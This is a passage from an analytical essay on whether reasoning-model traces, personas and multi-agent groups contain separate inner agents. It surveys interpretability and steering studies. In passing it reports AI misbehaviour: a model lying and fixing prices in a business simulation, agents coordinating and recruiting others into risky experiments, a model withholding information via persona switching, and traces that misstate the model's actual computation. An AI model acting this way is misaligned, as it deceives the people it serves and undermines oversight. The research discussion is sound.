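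| Behaviour | What counts as an instance | Agreement with human | R1 minus V3 | QwQ minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering | "Why…? Because…" | 0.63 | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Perspective shift | A move to a different idea or approach | 0.74 | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right…" | 0.86 | not listed | 29.3 |
| Reconciliation | "Combining these insights…" | 0.66 | 19.1 | 34.4 |

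A longer text has more room for questions, so the researchers adjusted for length. They fitted

Y = β × (model) + γ × log(length) + (an effect for each problem),

where Y is 1 if the behaviour appears more than once and 0 otherwise. The table gives β, which compares two models on the same problem at the same length. The adjustment is only as good as the formula, especially if one model's traces are nearly always longer than the other's. Still, the differences are large, and R1 also wrote more of this kind of text on harder problems.

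So the traces have many features of a dialogue. Oddly, though, the researchers don't list conflict, the behaviour most like a debate, among the significant differences for R1.

The definitions are also broad enough to include one person thinking alone. If a girl checking her homework mutters, "Wait, that can't be right. Seven eights are 56," she has shown a conflict of perspectives, and if she then tries another method, she has shown a perspective shift. A human rater following the same definitions would count both, so good agreement between the judge and human raters shows that the judge applies the definitions consistently, but it doesn't show that more than one person is speaking.

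We can describe the same kind of text without mentioning voices. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorts reasoning steps by type of mental work, using a scheme from education. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in reasoning traces but only 5.4% of those in final answers. The study compares the traces to a person thinking aloud.

### Does the dialogue help?

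Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that is active on words such as "Oh!" and usually marks surprise or realisation in conversation. They added the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

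Across 1,024 problems, strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8%. Measurements of how the steering changed the text make the gain harder to interpret.

| Change from the unsteered model | Feature strengthened | Feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percentage points | +27.7 | −3.3 |
| Conflicts of perspective per trace | +1.06 | −1.35 |
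| Perspective shifts per trace | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Questions answered per trace | +2.20 | −0.83 |
| Checks of a result against the target per trace | +5.82 | −2.30 |

Suppression removed more conflicts between perspectives than strengthening had added, yet accuracy hardly fell. If those conflicts were responsible for the gain, accuracy should have fallen a good deal. Adding conflict may help more than removing it hurts, or the model may have done better for another reason, such as trying and checking more combinations. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the ways steering could affect accuracy. Checking, backtracking and the other strategies they measured accounted for only about a fifth of the effect. They call the rest a direct effect, but it includes the effects of anything they didn't measure.

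The surprise feature did much better than randomly chosen features, so disturbing the network doesn't fully explain the gain. Random conversational features also beat random non-conversational ones by 4.2 points. But the researchers required the conversational features to be active near the start of a sentence and set no such condition for the others, so part of the difference could come from where in a sentence the features act.

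The study's reinforcement-learning runs used even smaller models, with 3 billion parameters. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the correct format, with nothing for conversation. Over 250 training steps, Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, and its text came to contain more questions and conflicts. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly changed. By step 120 the judge found two personas in an example trace, and the text had begun to use "we". (Mathematicians also write "we" in papers with one author.)

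These changes show that conversational text can increase without a direct reward, but not that it caused the improvement. To test whether it did, the researchers trained some models on 500 dialogues between two, three or four personas before reinforcement learning, and others on monologues that solved the same problems. At step 40, the Qwen models trained on dialogues had reached about 38% accuracy and those trained on monologues 28%. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures at step 150 were 40% and about 18%. A Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

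This is the best evidence that the dialogue form is useful, at least for training. But the two kinds of text differed in more than the number of speakers. In the sample dialogue, one persona reaches 20 and notices that the target is 32, and then another persona starts again, while the sample monologue goes straight to the right answer. The models may have benefited from seeing a failed attempt and a recovery, which a monologue could also have shown. Monologues with the same mistakes and corrections would have made a better comparison.

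*First Try Matters* (2025) supports this distinction between training and use. In the reasoning models it examined, reflective passages mostly confirmed an answer the model had already reached and improved accuracy only marginally. The passages did help as training data.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that models reasoned more efficiently, and still performed acceptably, when they were prevented from writing words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". The list of words came from the output of QwQ-32B, one of the two reasoning models that Kim and colleagues studied. The models can therefore do without many of the words that make a trace sound like an argument. They may still need to consider alternatives, since a model can change its approach without writing a word that marks the change.

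### Voices or verbal habits

None of these experiments tests for separate agents. Kim and colleagues say they take no side on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Two of them were less cautious in a later essay, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). It describes what happens inside a reasoning model as a "community conversation" and says that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of models such as R1 on hard problems. But Kim and colleagues changed that structure only in models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. For R1 and QwQ, they report only statistical associations.

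The claim about separate voices depends heavily on a second task, in which the judge counted the perspectives in a trace, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each, and assigned every word to one of them. When R1 tried to improve the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven perspectives, including one that invented alternatives and another, supposedly disagreeable and anxious, that objected to changes in meaning. The judge found only one in V3's attempt.

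The perspectives in R1's traces varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in V3's, even after adjusting for the number of perspectives. But objections sound disagreeable and doubts sound anxious. If the judge marks a new voice wherever the tone changes, it will count one writer who proposes, doubts and corrects as several people with different personalities.

To check the judge, the researchers removed the speakers' names from 1,196 public debates and asked it to recover them. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the text to the correct speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four.

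This shows that the judge can separate speakers when they exist. But every debate had between two and eight speakers, so the check doesn't measure how often the judge would find several speakers in a text by one person. A better test would include transcripts of individuals thinking aloud, with many false starts and corrections. The judge found only one perspective in V3's trace, which is some reassurance, but that trace contained no shifts or disagreements that could have misled it.

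The researchers also looked for the voices in the smaller model's activations. Strengthening the surprise feature activated about 316 more personality-related features and 391 more expertise-related features per trace, after an adjustment for length. But they had classified nearly two thirds of the autoencoder's 32,768 features as one or the other. One of the "personality" features responds to informal expressions of confusion or frustration. Any change that made the wording more varied could increase these counts.

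Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They picked features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, then took a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This alone activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A language model then constructed counterexamples for the remaining features, and none of the features it tested met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

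They didn't test the surprise feature, which Kim and colleagues had chosen for its link to conversation rather than to reasoning. But the same problem could still arise, because a feature that responds to "Oh!" may change how the model writes, and so what it writes next, without representing a change of perspective.

### Eight directions and one problem-solver

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked at activations more directly. They gave each of four open models instructions that encouraged a role, such as planner or verifier, and instructions that discouraged it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave them a direction for the role, much like the cheese vector in the maze network. They then measured how far the activations pointed along each of eight such directions at every token, and called the eight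 curves a polylogue.

A polylogue can be computed for any text, whether or not it sounds like a discussion. Suppose one role's direction is (1, 0), another's is (0, 1), and the activations are (3, 2) at one token and (2, 3) at the next. The leading role changes from the first to the second, but the larger value would switch in the same way if the directions had nothing to do with roles. The curves are evidence of roles only if they predict something that curves for arbitrary directions don't.

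The first test was whether the leading direction matched the role that another language model assigned to each paragraph. The score is 1 if that role ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. In a model distilled from R1, the directions averaged 0.51, compared with 0.50 for ranking the roles by how common they were. The directions scored higher than this frequency ranking in two of the four models. In the one model without special training in reasoning, they scored much lower, at 0.35 against 0.59.

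The directions also predicted whether the answer would be right, but not clearly better than random directions. Steering along them at chosen points raised accuracy by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in three models and lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. The smaller gains may be noise, since there were only 504 questions per model and no test of significance.

Herrmann and colleagues say that "polylogue" doesn't imply discrete agents or voices. Their eight roles come from a theory that divides one person's work on a mathematical problem into stages such as reading, planning, exploring and checking. Even a perfect match to these roles would therefore have been at least as good evidence for a sequence of activities as for a conversation.

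A written trace is also weak evidence about the processes that produced it. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which written reasoning often failed to reflect how a model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes training methods that reward traces for leading to the right result, whether or not they describe the computation behind it. A trace may therefore contain more or fewer voices than there were processes producing it.

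These experiments on traces and roles all used open models released in 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether newer and larger models write the same way or, if they do, whether the same explanation would apply.

### Is a persona a part?

A persona is a more promising candidate for an inner agent than a voice in a reasoning trace, because it can last for a whole conversation and has something like preferences. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, propose that a language model learns to imitate many characters by predicting text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. They describe their proposal as a useful mental model that may be incomplete.

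The proposal explains some strange results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training may have selected a malicious character. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, a "toxic persona" feature controlled much of this effect. That feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another study that Marks and colleagues summarise found an "Assistant Axis", a direction along which the Assistant lies at one extreme. This axis existed before the training that produced the Assistant.

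Anthropic's *persona vectors* are similar directions for traits such as malice or flattery, and the company compares them loosely to parts of the brain. Each direction is a component of the network, and when researchers strengthen or remove one, the model's character changes as they expect.

But the direction may determine which character appears without containing that character's knowledge or plans. Similarly, the switch for a car's sport mode is one part of the car, but driving in sport mode involves the whole car. A model that imitates a malicious chemist needs its grammar, its chemistry and its ability to follow the conversation, and it would use most of the same machinery to imitate a kind chemist.

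To show that two personas are separate parts, researchers would need to remove each one in turn and leave the other able to plan, speak and pursue its goals. Making a trait weaker or stronger isn't enough. Lee, Kondor and Ngo's theorem about opposed personas doesn't show that personas are separate parts either, because its personas need not match any circuit.

Marks and colleagues consider several accounts of where an assistant's goals come from. In what they call the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. In the operating-system view, the network is a neutral simulator, and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. Marks and colleagues illustrate this view with "persona submodules" that contain the machinery for simulating characters. Each character could have its own submodule, in which case damage to one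 would spare the other characters, or all the characters could share a single set, in which case damage would impair them all.

If the operating-system view is right and the characters share their machinery, the Assistant could be an agent without being a subagent, and it might still pass the tests of agency that a subagent would have to pass. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, and it agreed with competitors to fix prices and lied in negotiations. We can describe that as an agent pursuing a goal, but the agent would be a pattern in the whole network's behavior rather than one of its components.

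An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this reading. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between two tasks, one that the Assistant likes and one that it strongly dislikes. The message stopped just before the result, so Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the *user's* words. In one version, it chose the outcome leading to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the model that Anthropic had trained it from typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

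This result would be surprising if the Assistant were a separate part that worked only during its own turns, and less surprising if training had shifted the behaviour of the whole network. But a separate part could also affect the user's turns, and Marks and colleagues think the result is compatible with most of the views they discuss.

A third view is that a simple mechanism, called the router, chooses between personas. Suppose a model can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to imitate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone asks about them. In the second case, neither character lies, but the system still withholds information it contains.

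Treating Bob as a person inside the network would be misleading here. "Bob doesn't know" is true of the character, but the network contains the information, and Alice would give it if asked. The mechanism that switches between them might be a real module. If researchers could disable it, Alice should answer the question, and the model's other abilities should survive. Finding this mechanism would help an engineer more than describing Bob's personality at greater length.

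### Separate copies that exchange messages

Developers can also run several copies of a model and let them exchange messages. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) distinguishes such groups from debate simulated within a single model. The copies may have identical weights, but each works from its own text and produces its own output. An operator can count them, stop one while the others continue, or give one information that the others receive only if it passes it on.

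The voices in a single trace don't have this independence. When the "critic" begins to object, the network has access to everything the "proposer" wrote and the activations computed along the way. Deleting the proposer's lines would change the input for every later line. The critic and the proposer are therefore not separated in the way the copies are. The group of copies is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, since a great deal happens inside each copy and only messages pass between them.

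A single process that reasons in several voices can become several processes. Evans and colleagues describe agents that start new copies of themselves, give them different subtasks and combine the results. A model that writes "let's ask an expert" and then answers as the expert is still one running process, but if it starts a second copy and waits for a reply, there are two.

In 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a case in which the several voices were actually separate agents. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, METR analysed the raw reasoning of a large group of interacting agents and reported that they had coordinated and had recruited other agents into risky experiments. In its reasoning, one agent considered sacrificing its own success for the group.

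Anyone with the system's records can count the agents in such a group without interpreting their reasoning. But the claim about self-sacrifice relies on a reasoning trace, so it needs the same caution as claims about a single model's inner critic.

Even agents that are certainly separate need not bring different perspectives. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) had ten copies of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, debate for three rounds. On one set of problems, the debate reached 90.0% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for a single copy, but used 14.6 times as many tokens. The copies changed their answers only 2.2% to 6.1% of the time, whereas models of similar size without reasoning training did so 42% to 90% of the time. The study still found that the reasoning models tended to conform. Ten agents with the same weights may disagree less than the "voices" in one model's reasoning trace.
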